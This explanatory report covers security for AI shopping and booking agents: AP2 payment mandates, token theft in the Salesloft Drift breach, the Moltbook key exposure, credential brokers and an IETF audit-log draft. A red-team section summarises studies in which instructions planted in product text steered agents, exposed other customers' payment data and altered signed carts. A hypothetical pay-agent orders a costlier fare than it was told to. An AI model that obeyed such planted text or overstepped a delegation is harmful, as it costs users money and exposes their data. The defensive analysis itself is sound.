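The line-items constraint works for a shoe with a product number but is awkward for "one cheap flight", because someone has to list the acceptable flights in advance. Maya could leave that constraint out and rely on the price limit, or a developer could define a new constraint, such as "at most one change of plane". A verifier that doesn't recognize a constraint must treat it as failed, and the merchant can then ask Maya to approve the exact ticket herself.

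Even the €400 limit could be set wrongly. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but the example in that part of its documentation has a maximum of 100.50. A programmer who followed the example and wrote 400 would give Maya a limit of €4. The example for a total budget, 1000.00, appears to be in whole dollars. If a wallet read the budget that way, a programmer who wrote 40000, meaning cents, would let the agent spend €40,000.

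Trip-agent also can't pass its authority to pay-agent, because version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents. Pay-agent could prepare the payment, but it has to be signed with the key named in Maya's mandate.

AP2 also does not verify who runs trip-agent. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* describes this as the role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which puts a signed agent identity in the headers of a web request. With Web Bot Auth, the airline could link the key that signs the request to a domain name, but it would still need evidence that the same agent controls both that key and the mandate's key.

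### A dispute over a €900 ticket

On Friday, Maya finds a €900 ticket on her card and says she set a €400 limit. An investigator collects the mandates and receipts, verifies the signatures, recomputes the digests and rechecks the constraints. The result depends on which mandates exist.

| Records for the €900 ticket | What they support |
|---|---|
| An open mandate with a €400 limit, and a closed mandate for €900 from trip-agent | Trip-agent exceeded its authority, and a payment company failed to enforce the limit |
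| A closed mandate for €900 from Maya's own credential | Someone approved that exact ticket on her device |
| An open mandate with a €900 limit, signed with the travel company's key | The company claims that Maya approved the higher limit |
| No valid Payment Mandate | AP2 provides no evidence that Maya agreed |

In the first row, Maya can show that she didn't authorise the order. Her mandate allows at most 40,000 cents and the order was for 90,000, so the wallet should have refused to release a payment token. Without the mandate, the bank would have only her word about the limit. In the third row, her position is much weaker because she has to show that the company's screen displayed a different figure from the one it signed.

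AP2 provides evidence, but its specification leaves dispute resolution and record storage out of scope, so the card network's rules and the law would determine whether the wallet, the travel company or somebody else refunds Maya.

As in South and colleagues' proposal, the limit applies to each payment separately, so it wouldn't stop the agent from buying two €380 tickets. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to reuse an open mandate unless the earlier attempt was rejected, and payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. For repeated purchases, a budget constraint requires the verifier to keep a running total, which the wallet can do even across several airlines.

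Cancellation also depends heavily on trip-agent. AP2 recommends short expiry times and calls for the shopping agent to let users manage active mandates, but it does not cover managing them from a separate wallet.

### A purchase can be authorized and still be wrong

Maya's mandate contains her €400 limit but not her wish for a cheap ticket. Suppose flight 305 costs €290 and flight 217 costs €380. Trip-agent reads a false statement on a web page that flight 305 has sold out, so it buys a ticket for flight 217. The airline, the flight and the price all satisfy the constraints, and every signature is valid, but Maya has paid €90 more than she needed to.

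AP2's designers expect this kind of failure. In their documentation, they assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tell implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The constraints are meant to limit the damage, which is sensible because losing €90 is much better than losing everything up to the limit on Maya's card. But they work only if someone fills them in and someone else enforces them.

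### What the red teams found

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an agent that followed the older three-mandate version of AP2 with the user present. They built it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under each of three conditions.

With ordinary product descriptions, the agent behaved as expected and never ranked the attacker's product first. When a description contained a planted instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. When a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data, the agent exposed some in two of ten trials. One shopping task is too little to estimate how often such attacks would work in real shops, and ranking a product first is not the same as buying it. But the difference between the first two conditions is strong evidence that a merchant's text can control the agent's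 choice while the mandates stay valid.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran the unmodified reference code of version 0.2.0. They assumed an honest user and put all the attack text in merchants' product information.

| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another customer's payment method | 90% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
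| The signed cart differed from what the merchant had displayed | 56% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| A factual claim led the agent to recommend a more expensive product | 73.3% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

Louck and colleagues had refined the wording over several rounds against an agent without their defence, so these figures show what a well-prepared attacker might achieve, not the risk at a typical shop. Both models are also from Google's small, inexpensive line. But the factual claims worked at least some of the time on all seventeen Google models tested. They succeeded 23.3% of the time on the older Flash-Lite model and more often on the newer one. On one model from another company, they succeeded only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that training can help.

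A model can learn to ignore instructions in a product description more easily than it can learn to ignore a false statement that an item is out of stock, because honest merchants write the same statement and the agent needs to know when it is true.

The reference code includes two shopping agents. The one for absent users fills in a price range and a list of allowed payees. The one for present users, which Louck and colleagues tested, leaves these constraints empty, and an empty list passes every check. The omission is less serious when the user is present, because they see and approve the final cart. Maya would probably notice a price of €900, but she would be much less likely to notice that a cheaper flight still had seats after trip-agent had described it as full.

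*Beyond the Mandate*, a broader analysis by Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), identifies 48 threats to version 0.2 across five ways of deploying it, and rates eight of them "High" in at least one. The team demonstrated all eight on a test system it built, and likewise concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

### Which constraints would have stopped the purchase

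AP2's definitions give these results for Maya, assuming that every party enforces her mandates:

| What trip-agent does after reading misleading text | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Buys a €900 ticket | The amount range |
| Pays €380 to an unknown ticket seller | The list of allowed merchants or payees |
| Adds €15 of insurance to a €380 ticket | The line-items constraint |
| Buys a second €380 ticket | A €400 budget with a rule for repeated use, or a wallet that refuses to accept the mandate twice |
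| Buys flight 217 because a page falsely reports that flight 305 is full | Nothing, because Maya allowed both flights and the price is under €400 |
| Looks up another customer's card | Nothing in the mandates, because the lookup happens before they apply |

The wallet can prevent the card lookup with an ordinary access check that rejects requests for any account other than Maya's. Louck and colleagues propose a stronger defence, in which the agent never supplies an account name and the wallet identifies the account from the login session. Their software also records the products and prices the merchant displayed, then rejects a cart that doesn't match. This would catch a merchant who displayed a €290 fare and charged €380, which Maya's €400 limit would allow. In their tests, these checks blocked the card lookups and the altered carts without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

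For false claims about stock, they can only warn the user. The agent has to ask her before it chooses the more expensive of two matching products, but only if she hasn't set a budget. Maya's €400 limit would therefore switch off the warning that might have saved her €90. It would be better for her if ordinary code checked directly with the airline whether flight 305 had seats, just before trip-agent signed. This would work when the false claim came from a ticket agency or another website, but not if the airline itself gave a false answer.

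### How far each scheme has spread

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The September 2026 text is the first version under the name of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, and it expires on 5 March 2027. Meunier and Major list public implementations and a demonstration server at Cloudflare, but they don't name any agents that sign requests in ordinary use. Some agents evidently do, because the draft mentions deployments that still send the key's address in an older format.

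A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), could make those agents easier to identify. It defines a file in which an agent's operator publishes its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Sites would still rely on the operator's description of itself.

AP2 has public code samples for card and cryptocurrency payments, but there is little sign of real customers using it. Lumar (2026), a company that analyses websites, rated its adoption as "early pilots" on 28 July and found no verified production deployment by a third party. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they had no complete public deployment to examine. Maya would probably struggle to find an airline that accepts her €400 mandate this autumn, although any airline could already start verifying the signatures on trip-agent's requests.

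## Stolen agent tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach and the Moltbook exposure

Many agents still use plain bearer tokens, without signed requests or mandates to limit what a thief can do with a copy. In August 2025, a thief used such tokens to read customer records at many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales-software company Salesloft offers for other companies' websites. The thief took the tokens from Drift's cloud account and used them to call other services directly under Drift's name. No published account describes the thief tricking Drift's language model.

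Cloudflare, one of the customers, used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, and had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online system where it keeps customer contacts and support cases. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for this connection. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could therefore get into its customers' Salesforce accounts. Most customers probably never saw this risk, because to them Drift was just an approved app.

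### How the thief got the tokens

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices, an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the intruder had used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets and had copied secrets from environment variables. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

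SpecterOps infers that Salesloft kept the secrets for its AWS account in GitHub, so the GitHub break-in led to the AWS one. In September 2025, CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reported that Salesloft hadn't said how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were in that AWS account. This makes it harder to judge which defences would have worked, because some depend on what else was stored next to the tokens.

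Google's investigators published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) on 26 August. They reported that the thief used the tokens from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That number is best read as an upper estimate of successful thefts, since it includes companies that the thief may have failed to enter. CyberScoop counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed their involvement.

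The thief exported support cases, account records, user lists and sales opportunities, then searched the data for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the database service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think finding credentials was the main purpose. Support cases can contain them because customers paste in keys when they ask for help. Cloudflare (2025) searched its own stolen cases and found 104 working or once-working tokens for its services. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

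Salesloft first said, incorrectly, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic found one exposed mailbox, although its Salesforce account was untouched.

### Could the victims tell Drift from the thief?

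Cloudflare published the most detailed record of what the thief did. The thief first logged in on 12 August at 22:14 UTC, and returned on 13, 14 and 16 August to list the types of record, count them and look up the request limits. On 17 August they switched to a new IP address, logged in at 11:11:23 and started a bulk export of the support cases 33 seconds later. The export finished at 11:15:18, and the thief deleted the export job 24 seconds later. This hid the main evidence, but Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from other logs.

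The credential itself didn't reveal the thief. Security firm Darktrace saw the same pattern at one of its own customers on the same day, and the customer's log attributed the login to the application Drift, as Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, describes. Simplified, a genuine entry and a false one might look like this:

```
login   app=Drift   ip=(one of Drift's addresses)
login   app=Drift   ip=208.68.36.90
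```

The thief's login differs from a legitimate one only in its IP address. Darktrace's software raised an alert because the address was rare and the same user was active somewhere else at the time. It recommended disabling the user, but in at least one case the customer's settings required a person to confirm this. At a second customer, the thief logged in and deleted the export job within a minute, so a person would have had at most a minute to intervene.

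Salesloft later published a list of the IP addresses that Drift used and told customers to treat any other address as suspect. With that list, victims could separate Drift's log entries from the thief's fairly well after the theft. Some of the thief's requests also had unusual User-Agent headers, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which helped, but a more careful thief would have copied Drift's usual header.

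The address is weak evidence of identity, though. The thief had been inside Drift's AWS account. If they could have sent the requests from there, the address would probably have matched Drift's, and victims would have had to look for unusual behaviour, such as a chat agent exporting every support case at once.

Some victims may have had less evidence than Cloudflare. Kovrr's *AIDF Three Minutes Fourteen Days*, a vendor's analysis, explains that the relevant Salesforce log requires a paid add-on. No customer's log could have recorded the token theft itself, because it happened in Salesloft's systems.

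### How the companies ended the access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token for the Drift connection. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. This cut off both the thief and every customer using Drift. An administrator at each company had to log in and approve the connection again.

Other connections took longer to cut off. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after its finding of 28 August. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens by replacing the keys that Drift used to identify itself as an OAuth client. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so each customer had to cancel them at each service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

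The thief took Cloudflare's data on 17 August, three days before the tokens were revoked, and Cloudflare first heard about the problem on 23 August. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but had left its token active while it checked that nothing still depended on it. It planned to retire the token by the end of August, but the thief used it first.

### One hour or several days

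Services usually issue two tokens for a lasting connection, an access token and a refresh token. The client uses the access token to get data, and the data service accepts only that token. When it expires, the client can send the refresh token to the login server to get a new access token, so a customer's administrator doesn't have to log in every hour. In Maya's case, a half-hour booking needs no refresh token, but an agent that watches fares for three weeks does.

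A one-hour access token is much less useful to a thief than a refresh token. The timeline shows this for the thief's visits to Cloudflare. This assumes that the thief has a fresh access token at the first login and that the refresh token stays the same after each use.

| Time (UTC) | What happened at Cloudflare | One-hour access token alone | Unrotated refresh token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | First login | Works | Works |
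| 12 August, 23:14 | Nothing recorded | Expires | Obtains another access token |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Thief examines the support cases | Useless | Works |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Thief exports the cases | Useless | Works |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens | Useless | Stops working |
| Later, if nobody had revoked it | None | Useless | Works indefinitely under Salesforce's old default |

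The last entry comes from an older version of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, in which a refresh token is valid until a user or administrator revokes it. Administrators can set a fixed lifetime or an idle limit instead. Salesforce has also had an app, a command-line tool, whose access token never expired by default. *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends limiting that app's access token to 15 minutes and its refresh token to at most 90 days.

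Short-lived access tokens would have forced the thief to work faster or steal again, but they would not have stopped the export. It took less than four minutes from login to completion, so a thief who already knew which records to take could have finished it with a 15-minute token. The thief at Drift also took refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens, so the lifetime of the access tokens mattered very little. A server-based OAuth client usually also has to present its own secret to refresh an access token. Mandiant found that the intruder had copied secrets from Salesloft, but Salesloft hasn't said whether Drift's client secret was among them.

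Some platforms still allow tokens without an expiry date. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* requires expiring tokens for new public apps from April 2026 but exempts all apps created earlier.

### Rotating the refresh token

Refresh-token rotation makes each refresh token work only once. Suppose trip-agent has refresh token R1 for Maya's fare watch and a thief copies it.

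1. Trip-agent or the thief sends R1 to the login server.

2. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. It cancels R1.

3. The other party later sends R1, and the server refuses it.

If trip-agent refreshes first, the thief can use only access tokens that haven't expired. If the thief refreshes first, trip-agent's next attempt fails. That failure suggests that two parties have held the same token, so the server can cancel R2 as well and ask Maya to log in again.

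Single-use refresh tokens would probably have exposed the thief early at Drift. Drift was in daily use, so its servers would soon have presented refresh tokens that the thief had already used. Failures at hundreds of customers within a few days would have been hard to explain as a network fault. Somebody would still have had to notice the failures. A thief who could still read Drift's token store could also have copied each replacement token.

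Zscaler's case is harder because, if Drift's servers had stopped refreshing its token in July, only the thief would have been refreshing it, and no refresh would have failed. An idle limit helps with abandoned tokens. With a 30-day limit, the token might have expired before the thief tried it, depending on when in July Drift last used it. If it hadn't, each use by the thief would have restarted the 30 days.

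Rotation also causes trouble for replicas. If trip-agent's three replicas share R1 and two of them refresh at the same moment, one gets R2 and the other gets an error that looks like the result of a theft. The travel company can avoid this by having one component do all the refreshing and give the replicas access tokens.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave partners until 11 May 2026 to adopt rotation, the 30-day idle limit, PKCE and a list of internet addresses allowed to use a refresh token. PKCE protects the code that a browser carries during login, so it wouldn't have affected a thief who took tokens afterwards. Salesforce doesn't require proof of possession.

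### The address check that worked at Okta

The thief also had a Drift token for Salesforce data at Okta, which sells login software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the token failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept requests only from certain IP addresses. The same thief succeeded at Zscaler with the same kind of token, so this is the best evidence for any defence in the case.

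Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up the method takes manual work and the cooperation of every vendor involved. Many services don't offer it. The list of allowed IP addresses also has to be narrow. One of the thief's addresses belonged to AWS, so a company that had allowed all AWS addresses because Drift ran there would have let the thief in. Salesforce caps its new list at 256 addresses per app.

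Unlike Okta's control, Salesforce's new rule covers only requests for new tokens, not the use of existing access tokens. A thief who copied a fresh access token could use it from any address until it expired, unless the customer had also restricted ordinary requests. Judging by Cloudflare's log, four minutes of access may be enough to steal data.

### DPoP: a signature with every request

Proof of possession ties a token to a key instead of an address. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published as RFC 9449, does this with a signed JWT in a header of each web request. For Maya's booking it works like this:

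1. Trip-agent creates a key pair. When it asks the airline's login server for an access token, it includes its public key and signs the request header with the private key.

2. The server verifies the signature and puts a digest of the public key in the access token.

3. For each call to the booking service, trip-agent signs a new proof and sends it with the token.

4. The booking service verifies the proof with the public key that comes with it. It then compares the digest of that key with the digest in the token.

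In the notation used for the other signatures:

proof = Sign(*sk*(trip-agent), method, web address, time, serial number, *H*(access token))

A thief who has only the copied token fails at step 4 because they can't produce a valid proof. If they sign one with their own key, that key's digest won't match the one tied to the token. As with the basic WIMSE proof token, the time and serial number limit the reuse of an old proof, but nothing in the proof protects the price.

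Bradbury told CyberScoop that DPoP could have prevented the central problem at Drift. He is right if the thief copied only tokens, but DPoP would have made little difference if Drift had stored its private keys in the same AWS account and the thief had copied those too. Okta has a commercial interest in DPoP because its products support it.

The refresh token is another weak point. DPoP binds it to the client's key if the client has no secret of its own, as with an app on Maya's phone. For a server with a client secret, the standard relies on that secret instead. A thief with Drift's refresh tokens and client secret could therefore create a new key pair and request access tokens bound to it. To prevent this, Drift would have needed a stronger way to identify itself to the login server, such as signing with a private key kept elsewhere.

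In their draft *Separating DPoP Bindings for Access and Refresh Tokens*, Rosomakho and Weith (2025) of Zscaler propose letting a client use one key for its access tokens and another for its refresh token, because companies often keep the two kinds of token in different places. The travel company could give each replica a key for bookings and leave the refresh key on a better-protected machine. An intruder in replica 2 could then book flights until the access token expired, but couldn't renew it without the other machine.

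### Certificate-bound tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, ties the token to a certificate. When trip-agent opens an encrypted connection to the login server, it presents the certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The server puts a digest of the certificate in the access token. When trip-agent connects to the booking service, the service compares that digest with the certificate on the new connection.

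As with DPoP, a thief who has only the token can't use it. The connection already proves that trip-agent has the key, so trip-agent doesn't have to sign each request. But if the airline's gateway terminates the TLS connection, it has to pass the certificate to the booking service in a way the service can trust. The token also works with only one certificate, so if SPIRE replaces replica 2's certificate about every half hour, replica 2 needs a new access token each time.

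The logs couldn't show Cloudflare which of Drift's servers, if any, the export came from, but a separate certificate for each server could have.

### When the thief controls the machine

A security chip can keep a private key from leaving a machine. The program sends the chip some data, the chip signs it, and the program gets back only the signature. No file contains the key, so a thief who copies the whole disk can't use the key on another machine.

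Suppose that at 09:05 an intruder breaks into the machine that runs replica 2 and gains the same permissions as trip-agent. The intruder takes Maya's access token from memory, writes an order for the €612 ticket, and asks the chip to sign a proof for it. The chip can't distinguish the intruder's program from trip-agent, because both requests come from an account that may use the key. It signs, and the airline verifies the proof, which also arrives from the correct internet address. The airline's log then shows Maya, trip-agent and replica 2, and nothing in the cryptography indicates that an intruder placed the order.

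Every form of proof of possession has this limit. The check shows that somebody could use the key at that moment, but not that the intended program initiated that use.

The chip still reduces the damage after the travel company removes the intruder at 09:25. The intruder can't make new signatures from then on, whereas a copied key would work until the company replaced it. Before being removed, an intruder might have the chip sign proofs with later times in them. DPoP counters this by having the airline supply a fresh random value that the next proof must include, so the intruder can't prepare a valid proof before the airline has chosen the value.

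The table compares three kinds of theft from trip-agent.

| Defence | Thief copies only the tokens | Thief copies tokens and key files | Thief runs programs on the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token | Works for up to an hour | Works for up to an hour | Thief takes each new token |
| Refresh-token rotation | Works until the two copies collide | Works until the two copies collide | Thief takes each new token |
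| Narrow list of addresses | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| DPoP or certificate, key in a file | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| DPoP or certificate, key in hardware | Blocked | Blocked, as there is no key file | Works until the thief loses the machine |

The DPoP and certificate rows assume that a client secret alone isn't enough to obtain new tokens. Drift belongs in at least the first column, and Salesloft hasn't published enough to rule out the other two.

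A narrower permission would have helped in all three columns. Drift's token for Cloudflare allowed a bulk export of every support case, which an agent that greets website visitors seems unlikely to need. If Cloudflare had been able to limit the token to creating new cases, even a thief inside Drift's servers could have used it to steal very little.

### Warnings between companies

Besides DPoP, Okta recommends that services exchange security warnings automatically and have a standard way to revoke tokens everywhere at once. Both are part of IPSIE, a set of rules for business software that Okta is developing with other members of the OpenID Foundation. The warnings would work like the shared signals that AIMS recommends.

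Such a signal can't be sent until someone notices the theft. The thief was using Drift's tokens from 8 August, but Salesloft didn't announce that it had detected a problem until 20 August, when it revoked the Salesforce connections. An automatic warning that day would have been too late to protect Cloudflare's support cases.

It could have reduced the later damage. Cloudflare would have learned three days earlier that its data was at risk, and could have started replacing the 104 tokens in its cases sooner. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the export. Google could have disabled Drift Email when Salesforce disabled its own connection. The customers with API keys would have benefited least, because a signal about a Drift account doesn't cancel a key issued by another service unless that service knows the key belongs to Drift.

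The failed logins at Okta might have given an earlier warning, but its staff found them only when they searched the logs after the public reports. Salesforce was in an even better position to notice the theft, since it received the requests for hundreds of customers. Darktrace's two customers and Cloudflare all saw the thief at the same IP address, 208.68.36.90. One unfamiliar address logging in as Drift at many companies would have been a strong sign of theft, but each victim could see only the logins to its own account.

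### Moltbook's exposed keys

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It became famous in late January 2026, when many people took the posts as signs that agents were organising themselves. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that Moltbook issued each agent an API key at registration, and that anyone holding the key could post in that agent's name.

Within minutes of browsing the site, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* notes that exposing this key is normal for Supabase, the database service Moltbook used, as long as the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in it.

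The database contained 1.5 million agents' API keys, which Moltbook had stored in plain text. It also contained about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations included working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI API keys.

The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because one person with a simple script could register as many agents as they liked. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The ratio supports the claim about fleets, but it doesn't show how many posts came from a language model and how many from a person. Moltbook had no way to check, so a person could write a post, send it with an agent's key, and appear as an agent.

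The exposure made the names on posts even less reliable. An outsider could copy the key of a popular agent such as KingMolt and post as KingMolt. They could also edit posts in the database without an agent's key, which Wiz tested by changing a live post. So a post under KingMolt's name might have come from the agent, its owner, somebody with a stolen key, or somebody who rewrote it later. Wiz doesn't report that anyone misused the access, but nobody can rule out misuse during the exposure from the posts alone.

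The Moltbook exposure was worse than the Drift breach in one way, because stolen tokens would have been harder to detect in use. Drift's servers had known addresses, so victims could pick out the thief's connections. Moltbook's agents ran on their owners' machines around the world, so an unfamiliar address would have been very weak evidence of theft.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, at 23:29, protected the table that held the agents' keys, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44. By 01:00 Moltbook had closed the remaining gaps. Wiz's timeline lists four repairs to the database but no replacement of the keys. Securing the database doesn't disable keys that someone has already copied, so Moltbook would have had to replace them to be sure that no copies still worked.

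Moltbook could fairly easily have prevented the theft of the keys by storing only a digest of each one. A service that only needs to check a long random key can hash whatever key arrives and compare the result with the stored digest. A thief who read the database would then have found 1.5 million digests, none of which would work as a key.

Signed posts would have offered more protection. If KingMolt had signed each post with a private key kept on its owner's machine, editing a post in the database would have invalidated its signature. But readers would have needed to get KingMolt's public key from somewhere other than that open database, where an attacker could have replaced it with their own and signed the altered post. A signature also wouldn't have shown whether a model or its owner wrote the text, since the owner can use the key too.

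### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Some of Moltbook's private messages contained OpenAI keys. An agent can't leak a key in a message if it never has the key, so a separate program called a credential broker can hold the secrets and add them to the agent's requests as they go out. If trip-agent wants hotel prices from the supplier that accepts only API keys, the broker adds the key to the request and trip-agent never receives it. AIMS follows the same principle, as does Subramanian and Sengupta's wallet.

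1. The language model asks for a hotel search in Lisbon. Trip-agent's program turns this into a web request without a key.

2. The program sends the request to the broker and identifies itself, for example with its SPIRE certificate.

3. The broker checks whether trip-agent may make this kind of request to this supplier.

4. It takes the key from an encrypted vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the supplier itself.

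5. It removes the key from the reply, in case the supplier has repeated it there, and passes the results to trip-agent.

With the Astrix tool, the key ends up in the memory of the MCP server, a program that the agent uses, whereas a broker keeps the key outside the server.

Without the check in step 3, instructions on a malicious web page could lead the model to send its hotel search to `attacker.example`, and the broker would attach the key. The broker must therefore send each secret only to the addresses it is meant for.

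A broker keeps the key out of the agent's environment, so the key can't leak through a prompt injection that makes the model repeat it, a log that records the model's whole context, or a configuration file. An intruder who takes over trip-agent can't copy the key either. While they control the agent, they can still ask the broker to make requests, just as they could keep using a key in a security chip, but the broker can limit and record those requests.

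A broker wouldn't have protected the agents' keys at Moltbook, because those leaked from the service that issued them. A broker inside Drift's AWS account wouldn't necessarily have stopped the theft there either, because it would have kept hundreds of customers' tokens in one place, which is roughly what the thief found.

A broker at each customer would have been much better. Cloudflare, for example, could have kept its Salesforce token and had Drift send requests through Cloudflare's broker. A thief in Drift's cloud would have found no Salesforce tokens to copy. The thief could still have used Drift's credentials to send requests to the broker, but the broker could have allowed new support cases and refused bulk exports. Cloudflare would have had to run one more service, and Drift would have had to support the arrangement for every customer that wanted it.

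## Tying log entries to an agent and its principal: the IETF's AUDIT proposal

A credential broker can record every request an agent makes, but that record belongs to whoever runs the broker. Maya's booking involves at least three companies, each with its own log and its own names for the agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a common format for these records so that an auditor can combine them when investigating something that has gone wrong. The draft relies on existing OAuth tokens and workload credentials to identify agents and limit their authority.

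The first example is nearly the same as Maya's. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

Suppose pay-agent takes the booking agency's place. On Friday, Maya finds that she has a non-cancellable business-class seat on flight 217 that cost €396, when an economy seat cost €210. The price is under her €400 limit, the token covers booking, and every signature is valid, so the only open question is who changed "cheap" to "business class".

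### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it captures | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What a user and an agent say to each other, including approvals and refusals; also conversations between agents | Maya's request for a cheap flight |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | The order for flight 217 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and constraints | Trip-agent lets pay-agent book |
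| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do, such as a grant, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry | Maya approves searching and booking |

The fourth kind exists because an agent's permissions can change while it works. If Maya approved booking at 09:00 and withdrew her approval at 09:05, a saved copy of the 09:00 token would still list `flights.book`. An auditor who has every transition in order can work out what trip-agent was allowed to do at 09:14.

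All the records for one job share a trace identifier. Each also has its own identifier and a reference to the event that led to it. Pay-agent's order might produce this record (simplified):

```
{
 "event_id":  "act-31",
 "trace_id":  "trip-7f3a",       same in every record of this job
 "parent_id": "del-12",          the handover that led to the order
 "timestamp": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z",
 "actor":        "pay-agent",
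 "on_behalf_of": "maya-4821",
 "action":    "book flight 217, business, EUR 396",
 "delegation_chain": ["maya-4821", "trip-agent", "pay-agent"]
}
```

The trace identifier lets the auditor find the records at all three companies. The parent references put them in order, even if the companies' clocks differ by a few seconds.

Trip-agent has to pass the trace identifier along with its requests. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting it either in a new `audit` field of the access token or in web headers. An authorization server signs the token, so pay-agent can't change the identifier there. A plain header is easy to change, so a faulty agent could file Maya's order under another customer's trace. An auditor should use the identifier to find records, and check the credentials and signatures to decide whether those records belong together.

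Some services don't accept OAuth tokens. In a comment on the proposal, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, raised the case of delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or session tokens. A call to the hotel supplier that accepts only API keys would be such a step. Trip-agent could send the supplier a header with the trace identifier, but the supplier's own evidence of who called would still be the key `travel-co-7`, which five programs share.

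### Why everyone keeps records

Maya's app has her exact words and the airline has the order it receives, but neither has both. Trip-agent can observe both ends of only part of the chain, and its company has an interest in the outcome. So Kühlewind and Birkholz have each party record its own side instead of relying on a central observer that all of them would have to trust.

Suppose everyone did. The auditor searches for "trip-7f3a" and finds these entries:

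| Time | Kept by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Maya's app | "Book one cheap flight, at most €400" |
| 09:00 | Airline's login server | Maya grants searching and booking |
| 09:12 | Airline's fare search | Sends trip-agent two fares for flight 217: economy €210, business €396 |
| 09:13 | Trip-agent | Pay-agent may book flight 217 in economy, up to €400 |
| 09:14 | Pay-agent | Orders flight 217 in business, €396 |
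| 09:14 | Airline's booking service | Receives an order for flight 217 in business, non-cancellable, €396 |

Pay-agent was instructed to buy an economy fare but ordered business, so the fault appears to lie with pay-agent. If the 09:13 entry had listed business class, trip-agent would have chosen the wrong fare and pay-agent would only have followed the instruction. If pay-agent had recorded an order for economy while the airline had recorded one for business, at least one of the records would be wrong, or something would have changed the order on the way. The auditor would then want pay-agent's signature over the order itself to settle which fare it had requested.

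The draft is inconsistent about who writes the record of an action. In the overview, the agent writes action records and the service writes separate "service records". In the later definitions, an action record comes from the place where the call took effect, and services record the request as they observed it, "not as reported by the Agent". The later version is better for Maya because an agent that ordered the wrong fare by mistake may also describe that order incorrectly.

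Now suppose that one party kept nothing.

| Missing records | What the auditor can no longer settle |
|---|---|
| Maya's app | Whether she asked for a cheap flight or a comfortable one. Only the travel company's account of her request is left |
| Trip-agent | Whether business class was trip-agent's idea or pay-agent's. Pay-agent's company can claim that it followed instructions |
| Pay-agent | What instruction pay-agent received. The travel company's entry for economy is uncontradicted, but the travel company wrote it |
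| Airline | Whether the airline received the order that pay-agent recorded. If pay-agent's entry were for economy, the airline could blame pay-agent and nobody could check |

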